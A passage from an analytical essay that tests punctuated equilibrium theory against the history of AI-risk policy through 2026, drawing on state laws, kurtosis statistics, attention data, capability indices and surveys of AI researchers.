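The new majority soon began to argue about venues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Without a single body like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, several committees would each keep jurisdiction over part of AI policy. This would make a policy monopoly less likely and one large bill harder to pass.

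More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They intend to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus has no authority of its own, but it may keep members interested after news coverage declines.

### A jump in attention, so far

State legislatures did enact laws in these months. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are part of an effort to establish who is qualified to conduct them. Audits go beyond the disclosure duties that California and New York adopted in 2025. Crowell & Moring thinks fear of agent-enabled breaches helped prompt the recent state laws. That may be true of the final votes, but legislators introduced both California bills in 2025, long before anyone knew of such a breach.

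The table sorts the main responses by how far they oblige anyone to do anything.

| Response | Kind | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and California acts | Law | Companies and auditors covered by the acts |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Inquiry under existing law | Companies that receive a legal demand for evidence |
| Hawley's inquiry and the Australian hearing | Inquiry | Nobody has to change how they build AI |
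| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | No company |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Nobody, in law |
| OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company decision | OpenAI's staff, until its managers change their minds |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay | Company decision | Anthropic's staff, on the same terms |
| The superintelligence ban and the FRONTIER Act | Bills | Nobody unless Congress passes them |

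In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a punctuation in policy is a change much larger than the usual yearly adjustment. The new state laws do not qualify, since they add one more duty to an approach that California and New York had already chosen. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. Attention did jump, judging by the bills, the exit poll, the accord and the new caucus, although these are only signs, not the counts of hearings and articles that Baumgartner and Jones used.

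Counting companies as venues could lead to a different verdict, because a frontier lab that halts its own training has departed sharply from its usual policy. But a punctuation should leave a lasting arrangement, and no company had yet committed itself to one it could not undo. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic measured its concessions in days and weeks.

The theory also offers a reason for the delay, which Baumgartner and Jones call institutional friction. Obstacles such as vetoes and supermajority requirements hold back a response until pressure for it is high. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A strong federal law on AI risk will therefore need many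 Republican votes unless Trump signs it.

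## Did new images and venues cause the change?

Explaining a jump in AI policy first requires evidence that one occurred. A line on a chart can rise steeply without any sudden change, and a historian who expects a punctuation will usually find something that looks like one. Political scientists have a statistical test for whether policy moves in jumps, but it is poorly suited to AI risk.

### The general punctuation hypothesis

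Baumgartner and Jones's original theory concerned issues that escape from their specialists. The general punctuation hypothesis extends it to any institution that takes in information and makes decisions. Its members must notice a problem, agree on what to do and get the decision past rules that favour leaving things alone. In its simplest form, the argument is:

change in policy = (benefit of responding × strength of the signal) − cost of deciding

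Nothing happens until the benefit of acting outweighs the effort it takes. This explains the delay, but not why the change is so large when it comes. It is large because overcoming so much resistance takes a large campaign, and large campaigns tend to produce large changes.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, describe how Congress handled Social Security, the American pension system. Two presidents urged Congress to expand it during the 1940s, and members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, but for a decade Congress made only two very minor adjustments. Then, in 1950, it raised old-age benefits by 77% and extended them to far more people. The long period of talk without action on AI risk therefore doesn't prove that Congress will never act.

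If the hypothesis is right, yearly changes in policy should include many tiny ones, a few enormous ones and fewer medium-sized ones than chance would produce. Kurtosis measures this pattern:

kurtosis = mean of the fourth powers of the deviations / (variance)<sup>2</sup>

A deviation is the difference between one year's change and the average change, and the variance is the mean of the squared deviations. Kurtosis uses the fourth powers of the deviations, which gives extreme years heavy weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

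Suppose a budget stays the same for eight years, grows by 10% in one year and shrinks by 10% in another. The average change is zero. The squares of the changes add up to 200, so the variance over the ten years is 20. The fourth powers add up to 20,000, so their mean is 2,000. The kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the variance, which is 2,000 / 400, or 5. If the budget had alternately grown and shrunk by 10% every year, the kurtosis would have been only 1, because there would have been no stable years between the large changes.

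Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for American institutions over several decades.

| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Federal budget authority | 85.3 |
| Hearings in the House | 29.3 |
| Laws enacted | 23.8 |
| *New York Times* stories on political topics | 10.2 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| The Dow Jones share index | 7.6 |
| Votes in House elections | 3.7 |

Budgets jumped most and elections least, which broadly supports the hypothesis. Baumgartner et al. (2009) found a similar pattern in every country they studied, with higher kurtosis where decisions cost more. But American hearings have higher kurtosis than laws, even though a committee can hold a hearing much more easily than Congress can pass a law. The low figure for executive orders fits the hypothesis better, because a president can sign one alone. Biden's order on AI was signed and revoked within 15 months, and Congress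 passed no law on frontier models in that time.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure jumps. Ordinary kurtosis is unstable in small samples, so many use a more stable version called L-kurtosis. Others prefer the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the change is spread, or the shape of a t-distribution fitted to the data. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, tried all three on spending by the 55 counties of West Virginia. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient ranked the counties similarly, but replacing either with the t-distribution moved the average county by 14 or 15 places in the ranking. They had 18,834 yearly changes, far more than anyone has for AI risk.

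### What the attention series show

If the number of articles on AI risk doubled every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, the line on an ordinary chart would be almost flat and then shoot up, with just over half of the total rise in the final year. The number would have grown by 100% every year, so whatever caused the growth would have been present throughout, but somebody would still attribute the jump to an event in the final year. Because the percentage changes are all the same, their variance is zero and their kurtosis is undefined.

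Some of the growth in attention to AI could be of this kind. In the table below, the figures for legislatures and state laws come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), those for bills from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), those for news from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), and those for companies from *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). Roytburg and Miller counted the papers at twelve conferences.

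| What was counted | Figures | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023; 1,889 in 2024 | AI of every kind |
| US state laws on AI | 1 in 2016; 49 by 2023; 131 in 2024 | AI of every kind |
| US state bills on private-sector AI | 86 in 2023; 589 in 2025 | Private-sector AI of every kind |
| News articles on AI that use danger-related language | 37.7% before ChatGPT; 44.8% after | Dangers of every kind |
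| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 2.8% in 2020; 9.8% in 2023; 30.4% in 2024; 41.2% in 2025 | Risks that companies choose to disclose |
| Conference papers on AI safety or ethics | 510 in 2020; 1,871 in 2024 | Safety and ethics together |

Mentions of AI in legislatures grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, or at least 32% a year on average. In 2024, the year after the Bletchley summit, they grew by only 21%. The US Congress had also grown much more attentive to AI before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in bills and in reports for Congress more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses.

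The number of research papers also grew fairly steadily, by 31%, 41%, 26% and 58% in successive years. The smallest rise came in 2023, when governments took up the subject, although researchers need time to write papers.

The growth in state laws looks more like a jump. The number of laws grew by an average of 74% a year up to 2023 and then by 167% in 2024, but that average starts from a single law and would be quite different if it had started from three. The clearest jump is in the share of companies' annual reports that mentioned AI risk, which doubled in 2023, tripled in 2024 and then rose by about a third. However, these reports are mainly about the company itself, so "AI risk" is more likely to mean a lawsuit or a data leak than human extinction.

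News coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT, and the share of warning words tripled, but the proportion of articles with any danger-related language rose by only seven percentage points. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in the amount of AI news, and criticizes research on the news for not engaging with AI's risks. Researchers have followed the tone of AI coverage for much longer. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study of 30 years of the *New York Times* and another covering 1956 to 2018, which both found mostly positive coverage. Both studies end before 2023 and concern attitudes to AI as a whole.

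None of these series isolates AI risk as the danger of losing control or of catastrophe, and those that measure risk are too short for the test, because kurtosis has a low maximum when there are few observations. The company reports provide only five yearly changes, and the kurtosis of five values cannot exceed 3.25, barely above a bell curve's 3. The maximum for ten values is 8.1, and they reach it whenever nine of the changes are zero and the other is not, whether that one change is 1% or 1,000%.

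Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling many issues, because they had no series long enough to study one policy alone. A researcher could do something similar for AI risk by counting the relevant hearings, laws and articles back to the 1990s, then checking how rare the 2023 change was among thousands of yearly changes on other issues. New issues would still be a problem, because a rise from one hearing to twelve is an increase of 1,100%, and Jones and colleagues discarded changes above 1,000% since a few of them can dominate the result.

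The case for a jump in attention therefore rests on events rather than statistics. In 2023, governments held the first summit on frontier models, and company chiefs jointly warned of extinction for the first time. These events are reasonable evidence of a jump in attention to AI risk, but much weaker evidence of a jump in binding decisions.

### Capability rose while attention fell

If attention to AI risk did jump, the most obvious rival explanation is that AI improved. Hinton and several other AI researchers said these improvements had changed their minds, and the senators of 2023 were reacting to ChatGPT. One way to test this explanation is to find a period when AI improved but attention to its risks did not increase.

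Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of tests of AI models into a single index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. GPT-4, still the leading model at the time of the Bletchley summit, scores about 126 on this index. OpenAI's o1, fully released two months before the Paris summit, scores about 142. Epoch also found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

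Attention to AI risk at the summits fell in the 15 months between Bletchley and Paris, while AI became more capable. If governments simply worried more as AI improved, the delegates in Paris should have been more worried than those at Bletchley. So capability alone cannot explain the history, although this comparison covers only two summits, which had different hosts.

Governments were still interested in AI itself. They held summits about it, and many were keener than ever to attract data centres. Better AI seems to have kept their attention on the technology without settling what they thought about it. DeepSeek's model, for example, was evidence both that powerful AI was spreading beyond anyone's control and that America might lose an AI race. American officials stressed the race and concluded that they should regulate less. The same improvement could support opposite policies, which is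 some of the best evidence that policy images mattered.

The evidence is not conclusive, because the people in office had changed as well. Donald Trump might have dismissed talk of AI risk whatever image was popular. The theory can account for this, but its explanation is rather convenient. Baumgartner and colleagues list new decision-makers, along with scandals, among the things that can shift attention from one side of an issue to another. An election that brings in people who see AI differently then counts as a change of image, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a new image from the effect of new people in office.

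Comparing governments at the same moment gives a better test of venues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that American federal policy shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Federal and state policymakers faced the same models and read much of the same news, so the split between them shows that it mattered who had the authority to decide.

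Party control may explain some of the difference. In the podcast interview with Grossmann, Chinnu Parinandi reported that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt AI laws between 2018 and 2022. States also adopted fewer such laws when inflation and unemployment rose. He thinks legislators feared being blamed for seeming to encourage a technology that replaces workers. A full explanation of AI policy would have to include economic conditions, which don't depend on how people describe AI risk.

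### Products and incidents

Politicians do not read capability indexes, but a defender of the capability explanation can reply that they notice products they can use and accidents they hear about. This version fits the dates much better. OpenAI had been selling InstructGPT for ten months before it released ChatGPT. It trained the two in much the same way, but only ChatGPT reached tens of millions of people. Over the next two years AI improved a great deal, but there was no incident comparable to the Hugging Face breach, and attention to AI risk fell. Attention rose again after the breach.

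In other fields, Congress has reacted to events. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of congressional hearings, shows that the House Committee on Financial Services held more hearings, with more witnesses at each, in the years around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks really were failing, so the increase did not come merely from a change in how the committee saw them.

The effect of the 2026 breach is harder to judge. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Congress introduced several bills on the security of frontier AI that month. One of them, from Senator Mark Warner, would set up a system for testing models before release. But he introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility and only five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Senators can write a short bill quickly, but he had probably started on this one earlier. The breach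 may have increased support for such bills without prompting anyone to write them.

Visible events are a stronger rival to Baumgartner and Jones's account than index scores are, but they are hard to test against it because the theory already allows a punctuation to follow events of any size. This flexibility is a weakness, since pointing to an event cannot refute the theory. The theory can also explain why officials responded to the breach as they did. The White House treated the breach as a problem of security and company controls, whereas Senator Sanders saw it as a reason to ban superintelligence.

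Some researchers argue that technology itself advances in jumps. If so, government policy might jump simply because AI does. Jones and colleagues concede that even an institution that responded instantly to everything would change policy abruptly if the information it received changed abruptly. Attributing the jumps to friction or a change of image therefore requires showing that policy jumps more than its inputs do.

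Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, divide the history of AI into five eras separated by sudden breaks, such as the success of deep learning in 2012 and the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Two of the three work for a company, Ekta. They propose to detect breaks by measuring how quickly the mix of AI systems in use is changing, but leave most of that measurement for later. They also treat the acceleration in Epoch's index as independent evidence. That acceleration, from 8 points a year to 15, is fairly weak evidence for long periods of stability broken by leaps, because the index rose steadily both before and after it.

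*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) has much better data, but on electronic components. M'Hamdi and Jeong used 1.74 million product records to track the best available performance on measures such as memory speed. For 29 such capabilities, they looked for bursts, meaning years in which the best performance improved by more than about 26%. Nearly 78% of these bursts lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a burst, the first year supplied 79% of the improvement on average, though that share is high partly because the periods were chosen for their large first year. Components also differ greatly from AI models, whose abilities depend on training as well as chips. The study makes jumps in AI capability more plausible but doesn't show that they happened.

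### What researchers believed

Perhaps governments became more worried because experts did. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
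|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% |

The median researcher's estimate of AI risk did not change, even though the last survey took place in the autumn of 2023, at the height of the attention. Over the same period, AI risk went from a specialist worry to the subject of an international summit. This is as one would expect from Jones's argument that a shift in attention can change how people act even if their underlying views stay the same. The median is also surprisingly high, given that the profession's 2009 panel was sceptical about losing control of AI.

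But other answers did change. In 2022 researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047. Someone who still thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, but expects it 13 years sooner, has good reason to want governments to act. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 69% in 2022. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, so the public excitement of 2023 cannot have caused it.

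The estimates are uncertain. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI advances in general were to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have drawn attention to a danger that researchers otherwise overlooked. Roughly one in six of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. All three surveys came before the breaches of 2026, so they do not measure what researchers believed afterwards.

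The surveys are evidence against the simple explanation that researchers came to think AI was more likely to destroy humanity and then told governments so. The few scientists whom politicians met could still have changed their minds, and Hinton's opinion had more influence in Downing Street than the median response from 2,778 survey participants.

### Money and advocates

Donors funded work on AI risk long before governments took an interest in it. Musk and Open Philanthropy alone had committed about $40 million by 2017. If money produced political attention directly, some of that attention should have appeared by 2020. Instead, attention jumped in the months after the FTX Future Fund, one of the field's largest new funders, collapsed.

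Money does not simply explain more recent outcomes either. By early 2026, Leading the Future had raised about six times as much to oppose strict state regulation as Anthropic had given to the other side, yet state legislatures continued to pass AI laws. However, elections respond slowly to money, and those laws might have been stricter without the spending.

When AI risk drew governments' attention, philanthropy had already paid for many of the researchers, institutes and nonprofits that could tell a minister what a dangerous capability was and how to test for one. If governments had taken up the issue in 2000, they would have found hardly anyone to hire. Funders had a large influence on how governments responded, although they did not choose when the attention came.

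In *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, Shockley (2017) argues that Baumgartner and Jones give too small a part to policy entrepreneurs, people who put time, money or reputation into getting a policy adopted. Baumgartner and Jones often mention entrepreneurs who change images and pick venues, but Shockley thinks the theory would still work without these people.

Shockley bases his criticism on a distinction between explanatory theories, which identify what caused a change, and analytic theories, which describe the form it took. He considers punctuated equilibrium analytic, like the biological theory it came from. The founders of that theory insisted that they were describing a pattern in the fossil record, not proposing a new mechanism of evolution. Baumgartner and Jones do offer causes, such as shifting attention and bandwagon effects. Shockley replies that these explain why governments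 suddenly do a lot about an issue, but not why they choose one policy over another.

This seems right about AI. Positive feedback may explain why so many governments acted in late 2023, but it does not explain why they set up testing institutes instead of requiring licences for models, as Altman had suggested to the Senate. To explain that choice, one has to know that Sunak wanted a summit, that Hogarth was available to run a taskforce and that companies were willing to give access to their models.

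Shockley borrows from two economists to supply the missing cause. Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur disrupts a stable market with something new, while Israel Kirzner's notices an opportunity that others have missed and brings the market back towards balance. Shockley is more interested in what entrepreneurship does than in who does it. But the history of AI risk is full of energetic advocates who changed nothing at the time. Wiener wanted the greatest publicity, Good proposed an association and Joy had the protection of a famous career. If only successful advocates count as entrepreneurs, then entrepreneurs explain every success by definition, but if the failures count too, something else must explain why change came when it did.

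A formula that Shockley quotes from Baumgartner and Jones's own circle helps a little to explain the change. In it, the chance that an advocate will challenge existing policy depends on how much they want the change multiplied by how likely they think it is to succeed. Many people wanted action on AI risk in 2015, but few would have thought a government likely to listen. ChatGPT raised that expectation almost overnight, and people who had spent years on research wrote open letters. On this account, better AI led to change partly because it made existing advocates think a challenge was worth trying.

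### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, the political scientist who proposed the multiple streams framework that Perry and Uuk used, gave advocates a more specific role. In his account, problems, proposals and the political mood are streams that develop more or less independently. The advocate, or policy entrepreneur, has to have a proposal ready and attach it to a problem during the short time when the politics are favourable.

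This fits AI risk well. In 2000 Joy described a problem but had no workable proposal. By 2023 specialists had ideas for testing models and for using computing power as a threshold, ChatGPT had made the problem easier to see, and Sunak was looking for a global role for Britain. In Paris the problem and the proposals remained, but the politics had changed. Baumgartner and Jones would have to describe that change as a new image replacing an old one, which is true but explains less about why it happened.

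Kingdon's framework was designed to explain how issues reach the agenda, and it is weaker on what happens afterwards. It gives no particular reason to expect a safety institute to survive under a new name, or the European Commission to gain its powers on a date set two years earlier. Baumgartner and Jones do expect institutions to last in this way. They also explain how attention to an issue attracts more attention, whereas Kingdon's streams can meet by chance.

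The two approaches are largely compatible. Jones and colleagues borrow Kingdon's "window of opportunity" to describe the conditions for major policy change. Both approaches can also be fitted to almost any case in hindsight, because a historian looking for a new image or a third stream can usually find one.

### Naming punctuations in hindsight

Even experts can disagree about whether a punctuation took place. In 1998 the American tobacco industry signed a settlement with 46 states, and Shockley describes how three scholars applied the theory to it in the same journal. David Givel found that state policy from 1990 to 2003 had mostly continued to favour the industry, and concluded that there had been no real punctuation. Robert Wood thought there had been one, because the settlement brought new regulation and changed tobacco's image. Jeff Worsham thought Givel's period was too short, and after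 going back to 1945 he agreed with Wood.

They were studying a signed agreement with public terms, whereas the history of AI risk has several possible punctuations within only a few years. Someone writing in early 2024 would have placed the punctuation at Bletchley, a year later might have called it a false start, and in late 2026 could point to the breach. To avoid choosing the date that suits the story, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a change has to be to count, over what period and in whose decisions.

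Baumgartner and colleagues have done this for government spending. They wrote that they would have to question their theory of budgets if jumps did not occur at every level of spending and in every period. The case of AI risk needs similar conditions, and these findings would count against the theory:

- Steady growth. If hearings and articles specifically about AI risk turned out to have grown at a nearly constant percentage rate through 2023 and 2026, there would be no jump in attention to explain.
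- Decisions that came before the new image. Minutes might show that officials had settled on a policy for other reasons and adopted the language of AI risk to justify it. The records of the British government from April to June 2023, when its taskforce changed purpose, would be especially useful.
- Many failures. If images and venues often changed together without any effect on policy, then their changing together in 2023 would explain little.
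- Rules that accumulate whatever the level of attention. The theory expects long pauses and large jumps, so a small addition every year would be the wrong pattern.

The evidence so far best fits the last of these, because California, New York and Illinois have added duties for AI companies a few at a time.
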